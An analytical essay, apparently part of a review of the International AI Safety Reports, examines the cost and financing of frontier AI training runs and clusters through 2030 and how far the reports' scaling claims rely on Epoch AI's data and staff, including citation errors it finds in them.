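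In the 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that growth in chip supply depended on sustained investment, and they left open whether the returns would justify the expense. In the 2026 report they add cost estimates, putting the computing for a current frontier run at about $500 million and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. They warn of "a potential ceiling on capability progress" if the investments don't bring in revenue. Over the three editions, the concern therefore shifted from whether companies had the cash to whether they would keep wanting to spend it.

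In its 2024 study, the reports' main source on feasibility, Epoch AI wrote that scaling to 2 × 10^29 FLOP would depend on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but left a thorough analysis of that decision out of scope. Investment is harder to assess than the supply of packaging plants and power stations because it depends on what investors expect models to earn. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI also points out that companies can invest long before they expect a return, so even a reliable forecast of capabilities would not settle how much they will spend.

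The 2024 study still accounts for investment indirectly. Its chip forecast starts from manufacturers' expansion plans, which they would cut if orders fell. Its simulation also links growth in chip production to growth in data centre power, because a company that invests heavily in one will probably invest in the other. A collapse in spending would therefore reduce the supply of chips and power as well as the demand for them.

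### What one training run costs

The standard estimates come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, who costed 41 of the largest models released up to the end of 2023. The simplest method is to price the run as if the developer had rented every chip:

rental cost = price per chip-hour × number of chip-hours

This tends to give too high a figure, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates. The method that Cottier and colleagues prefer charges the run for the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

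hardware cost ≈ value of the chips at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

The 0.32 reflects how quickly newer chips offer more computing per dollar. At that rate, a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. Adding the cost of electricity gives the total cost of the run, which averages about half the rental figure.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy and that the final training run cost $40 million. The second figure covers only electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. As a rough calculation, if the chips were two years old when training began, they were worth about $420 million by then and would have lost another $37 million over 100 days, leaving about $3 million for electricity.

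On average, the chips make up 44% of a training run's cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%. Doubling the price of electricity would add about 9% to the cost.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments, failed attempts and research staff. They assumed that all development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. They estimated staff cost by multiplying the number of contributors by the share of time each one gave and by typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year including shares in the company. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total. The staff figures are rough because most papers list contributors but not how much each one worked. The estimates also leave out data centre buildings, training data and interest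 on loans.

The cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. At that rate, the cost would rise from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 to $500 million in early 2026, when Bengio and colleagues gave the same figure for current runs. It would reach $1 billion around the start of 2027 and $10 billion in mid-2029, so their range of $1 billion to $10 billion for "next-generation" models covers about two and a half years of the trend. They do not say whether their figures are based on rental prices or on depreciation, a choice that can change the result twofold.

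Costs also differ between companies. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Gemini Ultra's training run cost $30 million, less than GPT-4's, although it used more than twice the compute. Google designs its own chips and so avoids paying much of Nvidia's markup. The comparison is uncertain because Google doesn't sell these chips, so the researchers had to estimate what they cost to make.

A company deciding whether a model is worth training should look at the $40 million cost of the run, not the $800 million purchase price of the chips, because it can use the chips again for other models, for experiments or for customers. But someone had to raise the $800 million first, and would have lost much of it if demand had disappeared. A developer that rents its chips passes this risk to their owner, who will usually want a long contract in return.

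### The price of a cluster in 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI computing clusters that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The hardware cost of the leading clusters grew 1.9x a year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, which cost about $7 billion including servers and networking. If the trends continue, the largest cluster in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues add about $10 billion per gigawatt for the data centre itself, which brings the total to $290 billion.

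Training costs grew faster than cluster costs, at 2.4x a year against 1.9x. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training runs and rising spending on staff. Staff spending can't explain it, because the 2.4x rate covers hardware and electricity and excludes staff. Longer runs are enough to explain it, since training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4x a year, and 1.9 × 1.4 is about 2.7.

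Epoch AI's 2024 study reached $200 billion by another method. Completing 2 × 10^29 FLOP in three months would take about 30 million H100 equivalents, which would cost $900 billion at $30,000 each. But leading chips become 44% faster and 10% more expensive each year, so the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 24% a year. After six years, the same capacity would cost roughly $180 billion. Doubling the length of the run would halve the cost. *AI in 2030* also gives a figure of $200 billion. Epoch AI's staff contributed to all three estimates and drew on the same data about chips, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

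The cluster that Pilz and colleagues describe could just about complete the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run, taking 145 days using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. Over that time the hardware would lose about $25 billion in value. Extending Cottier and colleagues' trend to mid-2030 gives a similar cost of $23 billion, with a range of $6 billion to $90 billion based on their interval for the growth rate.

The larger projection in the 2026 report is for a training run using 3,000 times the compute of Grok 4, or 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP. Such a run would occupy four of these clusters for nine months, and the four clusters would cost almost $1.2 trillion in total.

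Amazon expects capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment) of $220 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about three-quarters of the cluster's $290 billion price, which looked extreme in 2024. At that rate of spending, building the cluster over three years would take 44% of Amazon's capital expenditure, and building the four clusters in the larger projection would take all of it for more than five years.

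### Money announced, committed and spent

Announcements are the weakest evidence of investment, because they do not commit companies to spending the money. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that its Stargate project would spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. Bengio and colleagues cite this figure as support for continued scaling. At the prices Pilz and colleagues use, $500 billion would pay for about 15 gigawatts of data centre capacity. The Stargate site that the 2026 report describes is planned for 1.2 gigawatts, which would cost about $40 billion at those prices. The rest of the spending depended on later decisions. A year before the announcement, the press had reported a different Stargate, a $100 billion Microsoft and OpenAI project for 2028.

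Executives can also overestimate future spending. Cottier and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, cost about half as much. But Bengio and colleagues cite a plan by Meta to spend $65 billion, and the company now expects to spend at least twice that in 2026 alone.

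The spending forecasts that listed companies give shareholders are more reliable, since investors can check them within months. In October 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, up from about $640 billion in January. Microsoft had just lowered its forecast by $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity, so the cut was not a sign of weaker demand.

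Signed contracts are firmer still, but it is hard to tell when the money will be spent. The same four companies and Oracle have disclosed over $3 trillion in commitments for leases, buildings, energy and equipment. This total mixes near-term costs with pledges that run for decades, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, in *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. Both figures come from an automated news summary, 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026).

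Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments of its own, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Adding this to the $3 trillion would probably count some money twice, because a cloud company that signs a long contract with Anthropic can use the expected payments to cover its own contracts for chips and power.

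Money already spent is the best evidence on investment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Chang (2026) notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that their 2026 total will be nearly three times their 2024 total, which means growth of about 1.7x a year.

| Stage | Companies | Amount | Period |
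|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | OpenAI (Stargate) | up to $500 billion | four years from 2025 |
| Forecast to shareholders | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720 to $740 billion | 2026 |
| Committed | The same four and Oracle | over $3 trillion | coming years, in part decades |
| Committed | Anthropic | about $895 billion | future years |
| Spent | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | over $515 billion | January to September 2026 |

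The forecasts leave between $205 billion and $225 billion to be spent in the last quarter of 2026, about the same as in the third. Microsoft blamed late deliveries for its cut, so this pause in growth may be due more to supply delays than to investors' reluctance.

Much of the money buys AI chips, as Nvidia's sales confirm. Its quarterly revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, with about 93% coming from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia kept $65.3 billion of this as profit. If stronger competition forced it to cut its margin, the same investment would buy considerably more computing.

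### The share that goes to training

Most of this spending will not pay for large training runs. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates from reported spending and energy use that large AI developers devote 60% to 80% of their compute to inference. This seems to contradict the 2026 report, which attributes the larger share to research and development, but the two may describe different companies. Google and Meta run AI models for billions of users of their other products, while a specialised developer such as OpenAI has long spent heavily on research.

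If Epoch AI's range applied to the four companies' $730 billion, about $150 billion to $290 billion would go to training and experiments. These figures are too high because capital expenditure also covers ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Final training runs would account for a minority of the corrected amount. This helps explain how the companies' capital expenditure could nearly triple in two years while the largest known training run grew less than twofold between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

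However, demand for inference need not reduce the compute used for training. Epoch AI argues that developers can trade one for the other, because a better-trained model needs less compute per answer to reach the same quality. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training let it cut inference tenfold, it would use 10 units for each, and its total would fall from 101 to 20. A company with many users therefore has good reason to train larger models. This argument assumes that the trade still works at larger scales, which nobody has shown.

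### The case for continued spending

Those who expect investment to continue cite revenue growth first. Epoch AI found that the leading developers' revenue had grown 2x to 3x a year. At that rate, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to match the cost of the largest clusters. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the conclusion, commissioned that study, but growth has since been faster than Epoch AI assumed. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Growth of only 1.5x a year would now take it to about $300 billion a year by mid-2030.

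Other signs that Epoch AI suggested watching have also turned out well for investors. In 2024 it wrote that a new model earning more than $20 billion in its first year might convince investors of AI's value. Anthropic now earns almost that much in a quarter, though from several models. *AI in 2030* cites a calculation that Nvidia would need about $200 billion in yearly revenue to justify its 2024 share price, and Nvidia now earns more than that in two quarters. Cloud companies are benefiting too. In *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, Miller (2026) reports strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

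Employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labour. Epoch AI's larger argument is that if AI could effectively replace workers, it would make economic sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that sum. One per cent would be $600 billion a year, twice the full price of the 2030 cluster.

But the calculation assumes that AI will reach a level of capability that investors are unsure it will reach. And if several companies offer equally good models, competition will push prices down towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit will go to customers. Developers could then struggle to recover the cost of training, even if their models transformed the economy.

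### The case against it

Returns diminish under the scaling laws. Removing a fifth of the loss that scale can still reduce takes about four times the compute. That is roughly one year's growth, during which the price of a run rises 2.4x. An early step of this size raised the price from $40 million to $96 million, while a later one raises it from $10 billion to $24 billion and removes less loss, because less remains. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although it had improved as the scaling laws predicted.

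Supporters of scaling can answer that customers pay for useful work rather than lower loss, and a small drop in errors can let a model that needed constant checking finish a job alone. OpenAI evidently did not see GPT-4.5 as a reason to stop scaling, since it later trained GPT-6 Astra with even more compute. Still, GPT-4.5 shows that a developer can get the technical result it paid for and find too few uses that justify its price.

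Adoption could also be too slow for investors. Bengio and colleagues report that consumer trust in AI is low on average and that many businesses struggle to use it successfully. They cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed they were working faster. In healthcare, a system that performs well in research may need another three to five years for approval and staff training, and a computing cluster bought today would lose more than half its value in that time.

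Software development, the largest market so far, has however adopted AI much faster. Coding assistants were widely used within one to four years of their release. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year is evidence against a general failure of adoption, but it doesn't show that hospitals or small businesses will adopt AI as quickly. The projected revenues for 2030 probably require customers well beyond software.

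Debt increases the risk to a company if its AI investment earns less than expected. A company that spends more on chips than its business brings in has to borrow or sell shares. If it borrows, it owes interest whether or not the chips generate revenue. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, $200 billion of hardware would be worth only $76 billion after three years, so chips used as collateral for a loan lose value quickly. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses to draw on, though Chang reports that investors are watching closely for returns.

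Anthropic has no such cushion. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating loss of $567 million, only about 3% of revenue, after a profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, rather than cash spending. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments are a greater risk than these losses, because they equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can meet them only if it keeps growing or if the payments are spread over a very long time.

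Circular financing makes demand harder to judge. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on renting the cloud company's chips, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and supply its computing. Such arrangements can make sense because the developer gets chips and the supplier gets a share of any success, but they also mean that a fall in the developer's revenue could reduce both the supplier's sales and the value of its investment.

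Payments from the people and businesses that use the models are better evidence, and Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue is large by that standard. But some of its customers are software startups that also depend on investors' money. A fall in investment could therefore reduce revenue across the industry just when developers needed it to replace lost funding.

Spending also can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. At 1.7x a year, the four companies' capital expenditure would exceed $6 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of the present American economy. The 10,000x projection does not require such growth. One of these companies could pay for the necessary cluster without raising its total spending above the 2026 level, if it put almost half of its budget for three years into that project. The 3,000x projection counted from Grok 4 would require a similar concentration of spending and a much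 higher total, so "sustained" investment alone would not be enough.

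## Which outside analyses the reports relied on

Epoch AI or its staff produced the sources for 12 of the 18 main claims that the 2025 and 2026 reports make about compute, algorithmic efficiency, data, chips and power. The reports' judgement on scaling therefore depends heavily on one organisation's data and assumptions.

### The claims and their sources

The table lists the sources cited in Bengio's 2025 report and in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. A claim that appears in both reports counts once, unless its sources come from different institutions.

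Some sources do not appear elsewhere in the discussion of scaling. Both editions cite the consultancy McKinsey and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, on chip factories. They also cite a New York Times article about companies hunting for scarce chips. The 2025 report cites an Epoch AI study by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos and a journal article by Coyle and Hampton on the falling price of computing.

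| Claim | Edition | Source | Institution | Year | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 4x or 5x a year | Both | Epoch AI's database; Sevilla and Roldán | Epoch AI | 2022 to 2025 | Records of past runs |
| The largest runs reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030 | Both | Sevilla and colleagues | Epoch AI | 2024 | Extrapolation |
| Computing per dollar grows 1.35x a year | 2025 | Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos; Coyle and Hampton | Epoch AI; academic | 2023, 2024 | Hardware trends |
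| Efficiency grows about 3x a year | Both | Ho and colleagues | Mostly Epoch AI | 2024 | Statistical fit |
| Training datasets grow 2.5x a year | Both | Epoch AI's database; Villalobos and colleagues | Epoch AI | 2022, 2024 | Records of past runs |
| Public text is limited | Both | Villalobos and colleagues | Mostly Epoch AI | 2022, 2024 | Estimate of the stock |
| Images and video allow much larger runs | 2025 | Sevilla and colleagues; Villalobos and colleagues | Mostly Epoch AI | 2024 | Model |
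| Images, video and sensors add tokens | 2026 | LAION-5B | LAION | 2022 | Description of a dataset |
| One company may own 10% to 40% of AI chips | Both | Sevilla and colleagues | Epoch AI | 2024 | Model |
| Chip production allows 100,000 times GPT-4's compute | Both | Sevilla and colleagues | Epoch AI | 2024 | Model |
| Communication between chips limits runs | 2025 | Sevilla and colleagues; Erdil | Epoch AI | 2024 | Model |
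| A chip factory takes three to five years to build | Both | McKinsey; CSET | McKinsey; CSET | 2020, 2021 | Industry analysis |
| Shortages sometimes delay chip components | Both | New York Times; two unrelated papers | New York Times | 2023 | News report |
| AI uses as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026 | Both | IEA | IEA | 2024 | Forecast |
| The largest run in 2030 needs 1 to 5 GW | 2025 | None given | None | None | None |
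| The largest run in 2030 needs 4 to 16 GW | 2026 | You and Owen; Pilz and colleagues | Mostly Epoch AI | 2025 | Extrapolation |
| American supply can support runs of about 10 GW | 2026 | Sevilla and Troynikov | Epoch AI | 2025 | Design study |
| AI uses 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030 | 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | Expert survey |

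Epoch AI's work supports all four claims about compute and efficiency, three of the four about data, three of the five about chips and two of the five about power. These totals would change slightly if the claims were divided differently, but every sourced limit on the size of a training run would still come from Epoch AI. The other sources cover matters such as how long a factory takes to build or how much electricity AI uses in total.

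Five of the 12 claims cite the August 2024 study of physical limits by Sevilla and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues also cite it for two of the OECD scenarios, the one in which progress slows and the one in which it continues, so the scenarios are not independent evidence on feasibility.

Epoch AI is also the source for the cost of a current frontier training run and for the chart of AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI or its staff produced 20 of the 89 works that first appear in the 2026 report's chapter on capabilities by 2030. The chapter draws on a wider range of authors for synthetic data, adoption and the reliability of benchmarks.

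### Epoch AI's people and funding

Epoch AI researchers also helped write the reports. Tamay Besiroglu was in the writing group for the Interim report. He and Anson Ho were two of the 28 members of the 2025 group, and Ho was one of 24 in 2026. Besiroglu is the second author of the August 2024 study, so the team that called scaling "likely feasible" included a co-author of the main evidence for that claim. Ho is the first author of the study behind the efficiency estimate, and both men worked on the estimates of the text stock.

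The informal reviewers whom Bengio and colleagues thank in the 2026 report include Jaime Sevilla, the first author of the August 2024 study, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5's training compute. The report gives Ho's affiliation but lists informal reviewers by name only, so readers could easily miss these connections. The contributor lists do not show who drafted which chapter.

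This overlap is common in scientific reviews, which need specialists and often cite the specialists' own papers. Its main drawback here is that few others on the team had spent years estimating training compute, so fewer colleagues could challenge the numbers in detail.

Epoch AI is a non-profit that also does paid work for AI companies. One of its major funders has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that supports research on risks from advanced AI. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, and Epoch AI has acknowledged that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that the 2026 report uses to illustrate recent progress. Such commissions create a possible conflict of interest, because developers raising money for data centres benefit from research that finds scaling can continue. However, neither project produced the estimates in the table.

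### How much the estimates confirm one another

Epoch AI's estimates often share data, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between estimates from unrelated groups. For example, if Epoch AI's database overstates the compute of the newest models, the projected size of the 2030 training run and You and Owen's forecast of the power it will need will both be too high.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* estimates have equal margins of error and that each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging the estimates then multiplies the margin by:

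√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If each estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, averaging five independent estimates on a logarithmic scale would narrow the margin to a factor of about 1.6. If the estimates' errors had a correlation of 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, averaging would narrow the margin only to a factor of 2.7.

Shared assumptions cause similar problems and are harder to notice. For example, a second team might have estimated one developer's share of the world's chips from use instead of ownership, and reached a smaller figure than the August 2024 study did. The estimates of how much power a training run would need and how much developers could obtain both come largely from Epoch AI, although the Electric Power Research Institute added some outside expertise by co-writing the white paper on demand.

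There were few alternatives to Epoch AI's work. The 2025 and 2026 reports cite no other database of training runs in their chapters on future capabilities, and without Epoch AI they would have given no numerical estimate of the largest feasible run.

Epoch AI also publishes its methods, so others can find faults in them. Whitfill challenged the efficiency study this way, as did Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI has also revised its own conclusions, and its estimate of usable text changed the most. Not all of its staff expect rapid progress. For example, the 2026 report cites Ege Erdil's *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines*, which Epoch AI published.

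Some of the studies were peer reviewed before the reports used them. Ho and colleagues' study appeared at NeurIPS and the 2024 estimate of the text stock appeared at ICML, both leading machine learning conferences. Epoch AI published the August 2024 study, which matters most to the conclusion about feasibility, on its own website.

The reports themselves went through several rounds of outside review. For the 2026 edition, subject experts commented on early drafts. The government-nominated panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then reviewed a consolidated draft. The reviewers included people who doubt predictions of rapid change, such as Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind could check the figures against their own records, though they had commercial reasons not to correct them. Reviewers can find weak arguments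 or implausible numbers, but they do not redo the estimates.

Together, the 12 claims in the table are closer to one careful assessment with wide margins of error than to 12 separate findings. None of this suggests that Epoch AI's estimates are biased.

### Independent work on the same questions

The 2025 report cites older research on efficiency in other areas of AI. According to the report, the compute needed to reach a fixed performance in image classification fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7x a year. The number of training examples that game-playing systems needed halved every 5 to 20 months, a gain of between 1.5x and 5.3x a year. These results also show steady improvement, but they do not confirm the 3x rate for language models.

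For the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues could have drawn on several newer studies from outside Epoch AI:

- **Electricity:** the IEA's *Energy and AI* and Norris and colleagues' estimate of spare capacity on the American grid both support continued scaling in a general way.
- **Efficiency:** Gundlach and colleagues' experiments point to slower progress, though still within the reports' range.
- **Data:** the Data Provenance Initiative's audit of web text points the other way, towards a shrinking supply.

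The closest independent evidence on chips is manufacturers' statements about expanding packaging and memory production. Sevilla and colleagues had already based their forecast on such plans, so citing the statements separately would have added little.

None of these sources estimates the largest training run that will be possible in 2030. The reports could have used them to check parts of the August 2024 study, especially the parts on electricity, but not to replace it.

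### Errors and gaps in the citations

The August 2024 study was 18 months old when the 2026 report came out. Bengio and colleagues used newer research on power demand and linked data centres, but they took the paragraph on chip production almost word for word from the 2025 report, adding a sentence about uncertain investment. Chip output has since kept pace with the study's assumptions, so the study's age did not undermine its conclusion about total supply. However, the share it assumed for a single developer needed rechecking.

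The reused paragraph also contains two wrong references. The 2026 report cites references 278 to 280 for the claim that shortages sometimes delay important chip components. Reference 278 is a paper on sign language datasets, and 279 is about policies for green data centres in China. Only 280, the New York Times article, fits the claim.

In the 2025 report, the same three works are attached to the same sentence, in the same order, as references 212 to 214, so a fault in one copy of the 2026 report would not explain the mistake. It probably arose when the writers or editors compiled the references for the 2025 edition, or earlier, and nobody noticed it when either edition was reviewed.

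The two wrong references do not affect the conclusion, because the feasibility judgement comes from Sevilla and colleagues, whose study describes real shortages of packaging and memory. Better evidence of shortages would, if anything, slightly weaken the case for continued scaling. The two are also among 1,451 references in the whole report, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026).

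Other lapses in the same chapters are more serious because they affect the numbers. The 2026 report uses an outdated figure for the text stock, cites LAION-5B as a source for video and sensor data, and gives no source for its 125-fold forecast. The 2025 report gives growth in training data as 2.5x a year in its summary but 10x every three years in the chapter. The second rate is about 2.2x a year, which would make datasets about half as large after five years.

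The 2026 report also supports a sentence about experts' disagreement over energy constraints with the 2022 paper on text.
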